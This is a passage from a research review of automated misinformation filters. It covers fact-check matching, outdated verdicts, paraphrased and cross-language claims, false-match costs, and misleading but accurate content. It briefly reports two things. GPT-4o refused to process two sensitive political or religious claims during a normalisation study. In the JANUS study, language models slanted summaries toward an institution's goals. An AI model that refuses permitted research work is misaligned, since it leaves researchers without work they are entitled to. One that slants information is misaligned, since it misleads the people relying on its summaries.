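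*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) avoids this problem by starting from misinformation found in WhatsApp groups and then looking for fact-checks. Fact-checkers had already checked 60 of 158 items in India (38%), 17 of 53 in Indonesia (32%) and 20 of 64 in Colombia (31%). Some were health hoaxes and scare stories that reputable organisations had debunked every year since 2016, so a filter has a realistic chance of catching content like this.

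It's harder to say how common such returns are overall. In a collection of more than 250,000 fact-checks, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, found that 11.7% of claims, or more than 21,000, had been checked more than once. That figure could overstate recurrence, because it includes viral claims that several organisations checked in the same week. It could also understate it, because when an old hoax returns, a fact-checker may just link to the old article, which adds nothing to the count.

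When the same claims keep circulating, one fact-checking article can cover thousands of posts. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19 based on around 4,000 articles, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). That is about 10,000 posts per article, compared with roughly 180 in Meta's EU figures for late 2024. The two counts cover different areas and periods, but a pandemic is probably close to the best case for a filter, because people all over the world pass on the same few cures and conspiracy theories.

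Recurring hoaxes tend not to mention a date. The claim that garlic water cures COVID-19 is as false this year as it was in 2020, and a warning about child kidnappers can be reused by changing the town's name. People often forward the old text or picture, which makes matching easy, and the evidence against it has long been settled. Claims about breaking news are harder to check and match because the event is only a few hours old, witnesses are still coming forward, and people word the claims in different ways.

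Even a new claim can get a quick answer if the evidence is available. Shao and colleagues recall that during Hurricane Sandy, a correction to reports that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded took less than an hour. Claims that depend on somebody's personal account are much harder to check. In the midterm study, all nine rumours about improbable election results had fact-checks, but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting did.

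Many false posts mix old material with a new claim, such as an old flood photograph that someone passes off as today's. An earlier fact-check may already show where the picture came from, which is very useful to a journalist. An automatic filter can't safely reuse the old verdict, though, because it may apply only to the old caption.

### When a verdict goes out of date

If old entries are the most useful part of the database, it matters whether they are still right. A fact-check that calls reports of an actor's death a hoax becomes wrong when the actor dies. *DEFAME* (2024), which describes an AI fact-checking system, gives another example. Snopes had said it was undetermined when lab-grown nuggets would reach shops, and lab-grown meat has since gone on sale in parts of the world.

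Statistics go out of date more predictably. "Unemployment is at its lowest for twenty years" can be true in one year and false in the next, but a filter that compares only wording would give it the same verdict in both. *TSVer* (2025), a test of how well AI systems check statistical claims, therefore gives the system the date of each claim and requires it to pick out the relevant period in the data.

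Evidence can also change while the facts stay the same. This happens often in medicine, where a new trial may overturn the research behind an old verdict. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) cites an experiment in which a system that took time into account scored 15% better on a standard accuracy measure.

The best-known case concerns the origin of COVID-19. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added the claim that the disease "is man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it removed. Groups, pages and accounts that repeatedly shared claims on the list could also be removed. On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". Fortune (2021) noted that the change coincided with President Biden's order for US intelligence agencies to investigate.

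Facebook did not say that the claim was true, and whether the evidence in February justified calling it false is a separate question about the quality of verdicts. Facebook was using its own list rather than a database of fact-checks, but a database filter would have the same weakness, since it keeps applying a verdict until somebody changes the entry. Loose matching could make this worse by extending the verdict to a different claim. For example, software could confuse "the virus escaped from a laboratory" with the claim that the virus was man-made, because the two are similar in wording and subject, even though a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having made it.

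An outdated verdict also does more harm when the platform has removed a post instead of labelling it. The platform can take a label off a post that people could read all along, but a post removed in March has missed the debate it was part of. The May announcement did not mention restoring removed posts. Fortune (2022) reported that by July 2022 Meta had removed 25 million pieces of content about COVID-19 and was asking whether it still needed to police the subject so thoroughly.

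### Dates, expiry and re-review

The easiest remedy is to record in each entry when someone made the claim and what period it refers to. A filter can then avoid applying a verdict on 2024's unemployment figures to a post about 2026's. But publishers have had little encouragement to be careful about dates. In September 2022 Google dropped the publication date from the fields it recommended for fact-checks because its search display didn't use it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removes datePublished Property From Fact Check Structured Data* (2022).

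An expiry date suits claims that will predictably go stale, such as one about a monthly statistic. Schema.org, the shared vocabulary of web markup that includes ClaimReview, already has an *expires* property, whose definition mentions fact-checks that may stop being relevant after some date. Applying one expiry period to the whole database would be a mistake. A two-year limit, for example, would remove fact-checks of hoaxes that have recurred every year since 2016, and these are among the database's most useful entries.

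Neither measure would have helped much with the COVID-19 claim. It concerned a single past event, so there was no later period to confuse it with, and nobody in February could have known that it should expire in May. Someone had to look at the evidence again. Schema.org also has a property, *lastReviewed*, for the date when someone last reviewed a page for accuracy.

With more than 250,000 tagged fact-checks and shrinking staffs, fact-checkers can't regularly re-review everything. They could sensibly start with entries that still match many posts, entries on subjects under active investigation, and entries that lead to removal. Some publishers have used verdicts that show a claim's status has changed. The labels listed in *MultiFC* (2019), a collection of claims from fact-checking websites, include "outdated" at Snopes and "previously truth! now resolved!" at TruthOrFiction. A filter needs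 a rule for such verdicts and a record of which posts it flagged under the earlier verdict, so that the platform can lift the labels and any penalties on the accounts.

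## Can a filter recognise a checked claim in new words, languages or images?

A filter can't use even an accurate, up-to-date fact-check unless it connects it with the post. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Debunked Narratives Across Languages* (Singh, 2024) traced the claim that a diet rich in alkaline foods can eliminate the coronavirus. People shared it in different languages, as text on WhatsApp, as a picture on Facebook, and as a picture with a comment on Twitter. One fact-check could answer all of these posts, but only if the filter recognises that they make the same claim.

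Sometimes a post matches a claim in the database without stating it. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, give the example of a German post that mocks people who believe in elections. Text in an attached image adds that an "occupier statute" would become invalid if turnout fell below 50%. The matching entry is "Germany is an occupied country". Anyone who knows the conspiracy theory will see the connection, although the post and the entry share hardly any words.

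### How researchers score matching

Researchers usually test matching software on posts whose fact-checks they already know, and look at how near the top of the results those fact-checks come. A common score is mean average precision (MAP). For a single post with *R* relevant entries in the database:

average precision = (1/*R*) × the sum of the precision at each rank that holds a relevant entry

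Precision at a given rank is the share of results down to that rank that are relevant. Suppose a post has two relevant fact-checks, and the software ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If a post has only one relevant fact-check, the average precision is 1 divided by its rank.

MAP is the mean of these scores over all posts. Suppose three posts have one relevant fact-check each. If the software ranks one of these fact-checks first for its post, ranks another second and leaves the third out of its results, MAP is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

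The software in that example found two of the three fact-checks, so a MAP of 0.5 doesn't mean it found half. MAP also differs from match recall in the earlier formula, because these tests, like those of Shaar and colleagues, use no threshold. MAP gives half credit for a fact-check in second place. That is fine for a journalist who reads down the list, but a filter that acts on the top result would have attached the wrong fact-check.

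### Six ways to change a claim

People repeatedly reformulate claims that fact-checkers have found false, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a contest for fact-checking software. To find out how much this matters, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, took tweets with known fact-checks and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, edit them in six ways:

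- capital letters, from normal capitalisation to a whole tweet in capitals;
- typing errors and slang, with few or many changes;
- negation, single or double;
- names, with one or all of them replaced, for example by a nickname, or with "a Harvard study" becoming "an Oxford study";
- a general AI rewrite, light or heavy;
- dialect, with versions in African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois.

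GPT-4o also checked the edits and discarded those that no longer fitted the fact-check. People who reviewed a sample found that every edit it had accepted was valid, but that it had discarded nearly half of the valid ones. The test may therefore leave out some of the more unusual changes people make.

The researchers tested twelve retrieval methods on two datasets. Eleven were embedding models, two of them given extra training on the task, and the twelfth was BM25, a standard formula for word search. The CheckThat22 dataset matches tweets with 14,231 short checked claims, and FactCheckTweet matches them with 59,951 full fact-checking articles.

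The table shows MAP over the first twenty results on CheckThat22, before and after each edit. The small model is all-mpnet-base-v2, which had 33 million downloads in one month around the time of the study. The large model, NV-Embed-v2, is built on a language model with about seven billion parameters, so it is slower and needs more storage. The starting scores differ because each kind of edit has its own set of tweets.

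| Edit | Small model | Small model, with each tweet first rewritten in a standard form | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and slang | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Double negation | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| All names replaced | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

The middle column shows the effect of claim normalisation, in which GPT-4o rewrites each incoming post in plain, standard wording before the search, much like the first step in the London example. Normalisation nearly closes the gap between original and edited tweets without any retraining, while extra training raises the scores. With normalisation and extra training combined, the small model reached 0.89 on the original tweets and 0.87 on tweets with all names replaced. However, normalisation adds a language-model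 call for every post, and GPT-4o refused to process two claims containing sensitive political or religious statements.

Some failures are even easier to fix. One model lost 35 points (0.35 on the MAP scale) when the tweets were all in capitals, because it treats "APPLE" and "apple" as different words. Converting everything to lower case before the search would prevent this.

The large model's near-perfect scores depend on having short claims to search. On FactCheckTweet, replacing every name lowered its score by 13 points, and the drop was still about 12 points after Magomere and colleagues reranked the top fifty results. On CheckThat22, reranking helped the weaker models a lot but lowered the large model's scores on edited tweets by up to 8 points. Adding another stage therefore doesn't always improve a system that is already good.

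It's also debatable whether a filter should match every claim in which a name has changed. A fact-check showing that Harvard didn't publish a particular study doesn't show whether Oxford did. A journalist checking the claim about Oxford would still want to see the Harvard fact-check, but a filter that automatically applied its verdict to Oxford might be wrong.

The AI rewrites did surprisingly little harm. On CheckThat22, they changed scores by between −1.7 and +5.3 points, and most models improved. This is probably because a language model tidies up a messy tweet and brings it closer to the way fact-checkers write. On FactCheckTweet, the small model lost 6 to 9 points, although reranking recovered most of the loss. These results somewhat ease the fear that AI paraphrases will overwhelm claim matching, but people who deliberately try to evade a filter would probably succeed more often than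 these ordinary edits suggest.

Magomere and colleagues also ran a test without artificial edits. Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers' tiplines on WhatsApp and elsewhere, supplied 721 claims from a different period and platform, averaging 150 words instead of about 40. The small model scored 0.53, or 0.62 with extra training and normalisation. The large model scored only 0.64, even though it had just 1,261 fact-checks to search.

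That last result is the best guide to how a live filter would perform, since a live filter constantly has to process claims from new periods and on new topics. It also fits the Google audit described earlier, where searches for two wordings of the same point often returned different fact-checks. A score of 0.97 on a familiar benchmark mostly measures how well a model handles tweets like those in the benchmark.

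### When the post denies the claim

In the tests above, a negated claim still counts as a match for the original. This suits a fact-checker searching an archive, who wants the article about 5G and COVID-19 whether a post spreads the theory or disputes it. But if a filter matches claims this way without human review, it also puts warnings on posts that dispute the false claim.

Adding a single negation to the tweets in CheckThat22 lowered the score of one embedding model, Sentence-T5-large, by 27 points. Magomere and colleagues think this happened because the model was trained to place contradictory sentences far apart. They count this as a weakness, though it could partly help an automatic filter by making it less likely to confuse a denial with the claim it denies.

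But the word "not" is poor evidence of what a post asserts. Magomere and colleagues illustrate negation by changing the false claim "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". In ordinary English, the new sentence means COVID-19 is less deadly than flu, which is even further from the truth. A filter that treated every negated match as a correction would let the new sentence through.

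Twitter made the opposite mistake during the pandemic when it labelled any tweet containing the words "5G" and "oxygen" to slow the spread of the theory that 5G networks caused COVID-19. *Enabling Contextual Soft Moderation on Social Media through Contrastive Textual Deviation* (Paudel, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) shows that the labels appeared on unrelated tweets and on tweets that debunked the theory. When a platform labels a doctor's correction this way, it tells readers to distrust someone giving them correct information.

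Even a filter that matches topics accurately can flag posts that dispute a false claim. Paudel and colleagues examined Lambretta, a leading system for finding tweets about a known false claim. On tweets about the 2020 US election, under 4% of those it flagged were off topic, but about 20% disputed the false claim.

A second model could detect each post's stance on the claim, but models trained on one claim have worked badly on others. Paudel and colleagues trained one on Reddit posts about the claim that Antarctica is gaining ice. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 on that claim but only 0.43 and 0.55 on two other climate claims, about urban heat and cosmic rays. Training a model for each new rumour would take hundreds of labelled posts, which a platform can't collect before it starts filtering.

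Their own method starts from a true statement on which the relevant authorities agree, one text that supports it and one that contradicts it. A language model then judges whether a post departs from the true statement. Adding this method to Lambretta cut the share of flagged tweets that disputed the false claim from 20% to 2.1%, and the system missed few additional posts.

That is a big improvement, and a filter that acts without supervision needs something like it. But the task was somewhat easier than real moderation, because Paudel and colleagues worked mainly with posts that clearly support or refute a claim. They removed neutral posts and questions from several datasets. In a real feed, many people ask whether a rumour is true or quote it without comment.

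A filter that spares everything resembling a correction may also spare misinformation written to look like one. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) deals with the difference between using words to assert something and mentioning them to discuss it. It warns that protecting replies to harmful content may also protect harmful content written as a reply.

### Across languages

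A filter for Hindi or Urdu posts could draw on far more fact-checks if it could use those written in English. To test this, Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues built the MultiClaim dataset for *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (2023). It contains 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages and 28,092 social media posts in 27. Fact-checkers had linked the posts to the fact-checks, either by naming the post in their ClaimReview markup or by reviewing it for Meta, whose warning on the post led to the fact-check.

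The best method placed the right fact-check among its first ten results for 83% of pairs when the post and the fact-check were in the same language, and for 56% when the languages differed. This method first machine-translated everything into English. Without translation, the best results from multilingual models were 70% and 22%, and word search across languages found only 6%, as expected when two texts share few words.

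Translation can also remove clues about which country a claim concerns. Pikuliak and colleagues mention a claim that educational institutions were reopening from 18 January. In English it could be about any country, while the original Bengali suggests Bangladesh.

Two years later, Peng and colleagues ran a contest, SemEval-2025 Task 7, on an enlarged version of this dataset. The best of the 31 teams returned a correct fact-check among its top ten results for 96.0% of posts when it searched within the post's language, and for 85.9% in the cross-language contest. By then, multilingual models had largely caught up with translation. Both results are excellent, but the cross-language one is less impressive than it appears.

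The organisers included same-language pairs in the cross-language test so that teams could not gain an advantage by ignoring fact-checks in the post's own language. Going by their counts, these made up about 36% of the test pairs, which explains how Robertson and Liang (2025), in *NCL-AR at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, could score 39% with a system that never looked at a fact-check in another language. If the winning system did as well on the same-language pairs as it did in the other contest, it found roughly 80% of the fact-checks that were in a different language.

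Of the 3,399 test pairs in two different languages, 2,337 linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check, and only 90 did not involve English. The contest is good evidence that software can connect Hindi posts to English fact-checks, but it gives almost no evidence about language pairs without English, such as Turkish and Polish.

Peng and colleagues also report that systems generally did worse in Polish and Turkish, which did not appear in the training data. A larger database can also make matching harder. The winner's lowest score was 91.6% in English, where it had to search 145,287 entries, while it scored 100% in Malay, which had 686. Pikuliak and colleagues had already found that a larger collection contains more irrelevant entries that the software can mistake for the right one, and that this affects some methods more than others. Developers should therefore measure a filter's accuracy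 again as its database grows.

Robertson and Liang tried to narrow the search by discarding fact-checks published more than nine months before or after the post. Their same-language score was 87.2% with this rule and 88.3% without it. The difference is small, but it supports the earlier point that a short expiry date would remove entries that are still useful.

### When the claim is in the picture

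Pikuliak and colleagues inspected 100 pairs of posts and fact-checks from MultiClaim and found that 13 needed a picture or video to connect the two. The software in their tests could already read text inside images, but for these pairs the words alone were not enough.

Reading the text in images does help. In a Spanish post from the dataset, the message says only that the left is creating confusion and always cheats. The claim is in the attached screenshot, where someone reports that ballots for the party Vox had been put next to those of a party called Volt to confuse old people. A filter that read only the message would have no specific claim to look up.

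Perceptual hashes like those Reis and colleagues used on WhatsApp work well for recognising copied pictures. But a matching hash shows only that the picture is the same, and the caption may have changed, as with the old flood photograph in the previous section. If someone posts that photograph with its correct date, the filter would be wrong to flag it.

Altered pictures need a closer comparison. *RW-Post* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which an AI model compares a post's image with one found in a search. The model first decides whether the two probably come from the same source, show the same event from another angle or moment, or have no close relationship. Unless they are unrelated, it then looks for signs that someone tampered with the post's image. A filter that skipped the first step might mistake the natural differences between two photographs of the same protest for manipulation.

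Anyone can use AI to illustrate an old hoax with a new image, whose fingerprint matches nothing in the database. The filter then depends on the words in the post, or on a model that can describe the image.

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, studied image posts on X in seven languages that Community Notes contributors had commented on, and sorted them by how they mislead. AI-generated images were especially common in posts about technology and science. Posts with false claims about vaccination disproportionately used images from news outlets to look credible. A filter that flagged every copy of such an image would also flag the outlet's own reporting.

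They found that images giving a slanted view of the truth were among the most common types. Such an image may be authentic and its caption accurate, so the database may contain no false claim for it to match. This is a separate problem from recognising a checked claim in a new form.

### Deciding whether the top result is a match

A similarity threshold is a crude test of whether the top-ranked fact-check is about the same claim as the post, so developers increasingly ask a large language model whether the fact-check is relevant to the post.

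Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested how well seven models recognise already checked claims in 20 languages. Six people labelled 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks that an embedding model had retrieved as similar. They judged only 16% of the pairs relevant, so a filter that accepted every retrieved match would have been wrong about the other 84%.

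The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant pairs, so that the many irrelevant pairs don't dominate. The best model reached 83% when post and fact-check were in the same language and about 81% when the languages differed. Across all the models, scores were about 4.5% lower in the cross-language tests. Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese were often difficult even when both texts were in the same language.

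The researchers read 420 of the mistakes and found that a shared topic caused about 65% of them. For example, the model accepted a match because both texts were about vaccination or quoted the same politician, even though their claims were different. This is a bad kind of error for a filter because the database has many entries on vaccination and prominent politicians.

The models date from before the second half of 2024, and current ones are probably better. But they can improve only so much on this test, because people often disagree about whether a fact-check is relevant. When human labellers judged the same pairs, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study also doesn't show how many relevant fact-checks the search missed, since that would require comparing each post with all 206,000 entries.

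In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System*, Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025) tested an embedding search on 1,000 posts in ten languages. The search put the right fact-check in the top ten for 76% of the posts. They then had language models filter the top fifty results. This filtering can remove irrelevant results and move a good one up, but it can't bring back a fact-check that the search left out.

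The same researchers used the embedding model to search for fact-checks from a particular range of dates. Only 2% of the results overlapped with those of a proper date filter. A system that uses the dates in the database, as the previous section recommended, should therefore apply them as an ordinary search condition rather than rely on the embedding model.

### What false matches cost

Suppose a platform runs a filter on a million posts, and 10,000 of them (1%) repeat a falsehood in the database. The filter has a match recall of 90%, so it flags 9,000 of these. It also wrongly matches 1% of the other 990,000 posts, adding 9,900 mistaken flags. More than half of its 18,900 flags are therefore wrong, even though both error rates seem low.

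The table shows what happens when the developer moves the threshold, and when fewer posts repeat checked claims. All the rates are invented.

| Situation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false matches | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Looser threshold: 95% recall, 2% false matches | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Stricter threshold: 60% recall, 0.1% false matches | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |
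| First filter, but only 0.1% of posts repeat a checked claim | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one loses 500 correct flags, a third of the total, but removes 9,900 wrong ones, nine-tenths of the total. In the last row the software performs no worse than in the first, but so few posts repeat checked falsehoods that wrong flags far outnumber correct ones. A filter that performs well during an election, when many people repeat the same rumours, could therefore do badly in a quiet month with no change to its settings.

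Even a false-match rate of 1% per post is hard to achieve. If the database holds 250,000 entries, each post has 250,000 chances to match the wrong one, so the system can make a mistake in only about one comparison in 25 million. This estimate treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true.

The calculation so far leaves out posts that dispute a checked falsehood. Suppose 2,500 of the other posts do this, and the filter matches them at the same rate as the false posts. It would then flag 2,250 of them, which would make up 20% of all posts it matched to the right fact-check, the same share that Paudel and colleagues found for Lambretta. A stricter threshold would not reliably remove them, because a post that quotes a rumour word for word to dispute it can get a very high similarity score.

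Some tools only suggest matches and leave the decision to a person. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that compares the first 100 characters of a text with a database of known fakes. It shows the user any match that scores above 40, with a link to the original fact-check. A second component compares a longer stretch of the text.

A platform could likewise have staff review every flag before acting on it. At one minute per flag, one person would need 315 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, to review the 18,900 flags per million posts in the first row of the table.

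## How can content mislead without stating a checkable falsehood?

Better matching can't help when a post contains no false statement to match. In early 2021, the Chicago Tribune ran the headline "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", adding that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating. The story was true, but the headline suggests that the vaccine killed the doctor, which nobody had established. A database may rate "COVID vaccines kill healthy people" false, but the headline doesn't make that claim, so a filter that compares claims should find no match.

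*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. The formula in the first section leaves out such content because it counts only false posts. A filter could flag every false post and still let the Tribune headline through.

A statement can also be false without being very misleading. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classed 18 of the 112 items in its study of AI fakes as only narrowly inaccurate.

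### The main forms

The report of the doctor's death is true but suggests an unproven cause. Readers see that the death followed vaccination and infer that the vaccine caused it. But when millions of people get a vaccine, some will die of unrelated causes within two weeks.

A true statistic can mislead by what it leaves out. In November 2022, the Washington Post published an article headed "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". That was true, but most Americans had been vaccinated by then. Suppose 900,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated and 90 of them die of covid, while 50 of the 100,000 unvaccinated people do. Vaccinated people then make up 64% of the deaths, although their risk is a fifth that of unvaccinated people. The newspaper changed the headline three days later, according to *Behind the Paper*, a post by researchers who studied how such articles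 spread.

A real image can mislead if its caption leaves something out. Someone could post a photograph of empty supermarket shelves with the caption "Our city this week, under the new mayor". If shoppers had cleared the shelves to prepare for a storm, the picture and the caption would both be accurate, but the suggestion that the mayor was to blame would be wrong.

A question such as "What are they hiding about the vaccine?" contains no claim definite enough to check. An insinuation can also attach a motive to a real event. During the 2019 UK election campaign, the BBC edited audience laughter at Boris Johnson out of a video clip. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) describes viral stories that then accused the BBC of "covering up" for him. A fact-checker can confirm the edit but can rarely prove why the BBC made it.

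A filter can easily miss a false premise in a long argument, even one it could match. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* gives the example of a post that calls for a policy change and supports it with several claims, one of them provably false. Software that extracts only the post's main point will find an opinion, which no fact-check can refute. If it extracts every claim, it may find the false one, but someone still has to decide whether the argument depends on it.

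People can assemble a false story from accurate reports. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, describe an example from allegations about the 2020 US election. After a mail carrier in West Virginia pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud, a Twitter user with a history of sharing fake news about voter fraud posted an accurate local report of the case with the comment "But but but this would never really happen!!!" The false idea that fraud was common enough to decide the election came from putting many such cases together, which a filter that examines one post at a time can't detect.

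Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gives some idea of how common the different forms are, based on 2,216 public messages from 2019 to 2025 that fact-checkers had examined. An AI model drafted the labels and people checked them. The table sorts 2,052 of the messages by the main way each one misled.

| Main way of misleading | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | 509 | 24.8% |
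| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 468 | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 361 | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 330 | 16.1% |
| Real content in the wrong context | 230 | 11.2% |
| Words or actions attributed to the wrong source | 154 | 7.5% |

A filter could still catch many of the 84% of messages, because exaggerations and wrong attributions usually involve a false statement, as do many of the others. The figure also excludes misleading content that fact-checkers passed over, which is probably the larger part. Guo and colleagues similarly found that manipulated information was far more common than invented information in their much larger collection of claims.

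Filters that screen chatbots' answers have the same problem. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario came with three facts in favour and three against. The models summarised these facts once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as gaining customers. The goal made little difference to which facts the models included, but all 12 moved favourable facts nearer the beginning and used more favourable language, such as calling a maximum of $8,900 "just $8,900". A database filter would have nothing to flag in answers like these. The study did not test whether the summaries changed readers' decisions, so the practical effect is uncertain.

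### Vaccine stories that nobody flagged

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much harm such content does in a May 2024 paper in *Science*. They reasoned that content can change behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it, so they measured persuasion in experiments and combined the results with Facebook's viewing data.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes one of the experiments, in which 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They said before and afterwards how willing they were to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a lot between pieces.

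The other experiment followed the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, surprise and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Once the researchers allowed for this, it made no significant difference whether the headline was false, or whether the article came from a mainstream outlet or a low-quality site.

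The researchers then used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine. Publishers had put these out in the first three months of 2021, and Facebook users had publicly shared each one more than 100 times. In simplified form, the calculation is:

effect per user = sum over all links of (views of the link ÷ number of users) × (predicted effect of one view)

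MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the links received 2.7 billion views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false, out of context or a mixture received 8.7 million of these, or 0.3%. Links from low-credibility sites received 5.1%. The Tribune story alone had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, so it would have had the same total effect if each view had been about a sixth as persuasive.

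CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Because the 0.05 figure is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 41 to 51.

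The 8.7 million views, spread over 233 million US users, come to about 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, that would lower intentions by 0.056 points, close to the smaller published estimate.

The larger estimate depends more on assumptions. The researchers tested only 130 headlines and predicted the effects of the rest. Their calculation also assumes that a headline someone scrolls past on Facebook has the same effect as one shown to a survey participant. Adding up the effects of every view assumes that a tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. If each further headline has less effect, the estimate for unflagged stories is too high, and so is the ratio, because most users saw no flagged links.

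The experiments also measured intentions, which people don't always act on. A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million users would be about 5.4 million people. The researchers estimated that about 3 million people might otherwise have been vaccinated, presumably because some who intend to get vaccinated never do. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls the 3 million figure a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate.

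Flagged links had so few views partly because Facebook demoted them. Nobody knows how many views they would have had otherwise, so the data don't show that fact-checking achieved one forty-sixth of what it could have. The data also exclude photos, videos and plain text posts, which may have a different balance of false and merely misleading content.

Unflagged posts are not necessarily accurate, although CIDRAP called them truthful in its headline. They include any false stories that fact-checkers missed. But most of the unflagged group's estimated effect came from mainstream sites, so missed hoaxes on fringe sites can't explain much of the difference.

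Despite these reservations, the study is strong evidence that a filter can work well and still leave most of the harm in place. If the estimates are right, removing every remaining view of a flagged link would have cut the combined 2.33-point effect by only about 2%.

### How accurate news supports misleading stories

The Tribune and Washington Post headlines could have misled people who simply came across them. Goel and colleagues studied what happens when people who spread fake news also share accurate articles. Their data, from May 2018 to November 2021, came from a panel of 1.6 million US Twitter users matched to voter records.

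Goel and colleagues calculated how likely each mainstream article was to be shared by people who also shared articles from fake-news sites, adjusting for article popularity. They compared the top 1% of articles on this measure with articles from the same outlets outside the top 5%. They then used software to search both groups for "narratives", short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccinated people spread virus". They had collected more than 27,000 narratives that recurred on fake-news sites or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

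Mainstream articles that circulated alongside fake news contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 for the other articles. After the researchers allowed for the politics of the people sharing them, the articles that circulated alongside fake news still had 1.24 times the odds of containing such a narrative. On average, about 121 people in the data shared each of these mainstream articles, while about 58 shared each fake-news article.

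The software couldn't tell whether an article supported a narrative or denied it in the next sentence, so the researchers read some of the articles themselves. Of nine articles with narratives about vaccinated people spreading disease, three had misleading headlines. One was "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant", from The Hill, a US political news outlet. This headline leaves out that unvaccinated people were also spreading the virus, though the article itself was more careful. Another two articles, from 2015 and 2017, reported problems with older vaccines, and Twitter users later presented them as evidence about the COVID-19 vaccines. The other four had no obvious misleading use.

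People used old news in the election case too. Those who had shared fake news about voter fraud circulated a 2012 New York Times article, "As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections". Of 99 Washington Post articles on the subject, the one they shared most was an August 2020 history piece about a plot to use mail-in ballots to stop Abraham Lincoln's re-election in 1864.

Some of these users may have been sharing articles to criticise them. To test this, three people read 100 randomly chosen tweets in which users with a history of sharing fake news linked to trustworthy outlets. A majority judged only three of the tweets to be critical. The study doesn't show whether the other users meant to mislead or sincerely believed that the articles supported their view, but their intent would make no difference to a filter.

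Lee, Booth and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation is not about Bad Facts*, found that far-right and fringe groups spread their views through factually correct articles from established outlets, chosen from a narrow range of topics. Such articles appeal partly because of the outlet's reputation. For example, one user wrote that "even The NY Times" had agreed about mail-in ballots.

Headlines matter because many people read nothing else. According to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts found that people shared 75% of news links without opening them. The Tribune article explained that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never read that far.

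### Could a filter match what a post implies?

An article can mislead even when all its statements are accurate, and checking them one at a time won't reveal this. *The Missing Parts* (2025) describes a politician's claim that used a correct unemployment figure. A standard AI fact-checking model rated the claim true, but a system that also looked for important omissions rated it half-true because the claim left out job quality and the size of the workforce.

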